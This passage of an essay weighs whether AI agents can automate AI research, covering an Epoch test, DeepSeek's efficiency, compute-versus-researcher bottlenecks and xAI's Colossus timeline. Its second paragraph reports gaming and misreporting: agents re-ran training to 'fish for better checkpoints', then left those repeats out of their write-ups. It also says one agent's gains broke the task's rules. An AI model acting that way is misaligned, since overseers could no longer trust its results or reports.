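*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI agents can do this kind of research. Epoch chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and tested models whose training data predated it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method that improved on an existing one. They had to come up with the ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

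On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower. After accounting for this and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups omitted the repeats or mentioned them only in passing.

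One objection is that 3,000 GPU-hours is very little, since Khatri's team used more than 130 times as much to develop its recipe. But the agents used part of their GPU-hours trying to get lucky results, so with more chips they would probably have done more of the same. Newer models also fell short, although they seemed to have learned the human technique from their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. This suggests the agents had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

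Epoch tested only one invention, and another might have been easier. But Prime Intellect got a similar result in August 2026, when it let several models run AI research on their own. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and dealt with noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. These results may soon be out of date. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

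DeepSeek shows how much human ideas can do with limited hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

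V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used more than ten times as much computing to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1.

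This is good evidence that a clever team can save a lot of computation, but weaker evidence that computation doesn't matter, because DeepSeek was mostly catching up with abilities that others had already shown to be possible. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading private models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the American ones.

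Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought this outcome was unlikely or very unlikely.

Someone could agree with the majority in the survey and still expect more computing power to solve famous mathematical problems, because AGI is a much higher standard. The survey is therefore not a forecast that progress would stop, though it is often quoted as one. It is unclear what "current approaches" covers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was only just becoming common at the time, and the respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs.

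Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expected another 100-fold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn a new skill from far fewer examples. He also pointed out that AlexNet had needed only two GPUs, and that the experiments behind the transformer had used no more than 64.

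Sutskever is right that researchers have developed important ideas on modest computers. But the transformer became important because companies later ran it on huge ones, where its advantage over older networks is much larger. His company had much less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so he had a reason to hope that ideas would matter more. The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 shows that there was still a lot to gain from pretraining. But OpenAI hasn't said how much of the fall came from extra computation, and models still need far more examples than people do.

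### Are chips or researchers the bottleneck?

If AI agents become good researchers, a company could run thousands of them at once. Whether this would speed up progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

A company that suddenly had 100 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments would not progress any faster if every idea needed an experiment and the chips were already fully used. If researchers could easily replace experiments with careful thought, and the two mattered equally, progress could become about 50 times as fast. Under an intermediate assumption common in economics, that output depends on the square root of the number of researchers and the square root of the number of chips, progress would be 10 times as fast.

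In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. When they counted all research computing alike, the two seemed easy to substitute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best current models, neither seemed able to replace the other. The results differ because the models keep growing, so each full-sized experiment uses more chips. Four companies and ten years of data are too little to show which count is right.

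Studies of scaling partly support both sides. Zheng's team could predict the results of runs 100 times larger than their experiments, so a good researcher can learn a lot without using a whole cluster. But Khatri's team found that some methods that look best in short runs do worse in long ones, so researchers who only ran small experiments would sometimes choose the wrong method.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in chips or staff. They estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of progress, takes about 15% more effective computation. Suppose better algorithms have to supply all of that increase, and efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, as it roughly has in the past. Then progress keeps speeding up only if each one-point improvement makes research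 at least 15% more productive.

They think the real figure is lower. Anthropic engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, after Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate because people tend to exaggerate how much time a tool saves them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

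These figures come from a simple model with uncertain inputs, and they could change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents and experiments share the same chips, so a company with plenty of AI researchers still has to divide its chips between running them and testing their ideas.

### From a new cluster to a new model

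Even when a larger machine leads to a better model, the process takes time. The best-documented case is Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis, because Elon Musk announced most of the stages.

xAI says it built the first part of Colossus in 122 days. At the beginning of September 2024, Musk announced that its 100,000 H100 chips were online. In early January 2025 he said that pretraining for Grok 3 was complete, with ten times as much computation as for Grok 2. xAI released the model on 17 February. The delay was therefore about five and a half months from the finished cluster to the model, and about nine and a half from the start of construction.

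Most of the time after September was spent running the computation. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s do about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so four months gives roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that wants to use ten times as much computation as before has to wait for it to run, however good its engineers are.

xAI was also unusually fast. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that a machine of this size would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working. On that schedule, Grok 3 would have come out about four and a half years after xAI decided to build the cluster.

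Grok 3 was one of the best models when it came out but not far ahead of its rivals, and Google released a stronger one within weeks. xAI then doubled the cluster and used it for much more reinforcement learning on Grok 4, released that July.

A company that already has a strong model can put extra chips to use much faster. OpenAI moved thousands of agents onto the Navier–Stokes problem partway through its attempt, and they had a proof the same week.
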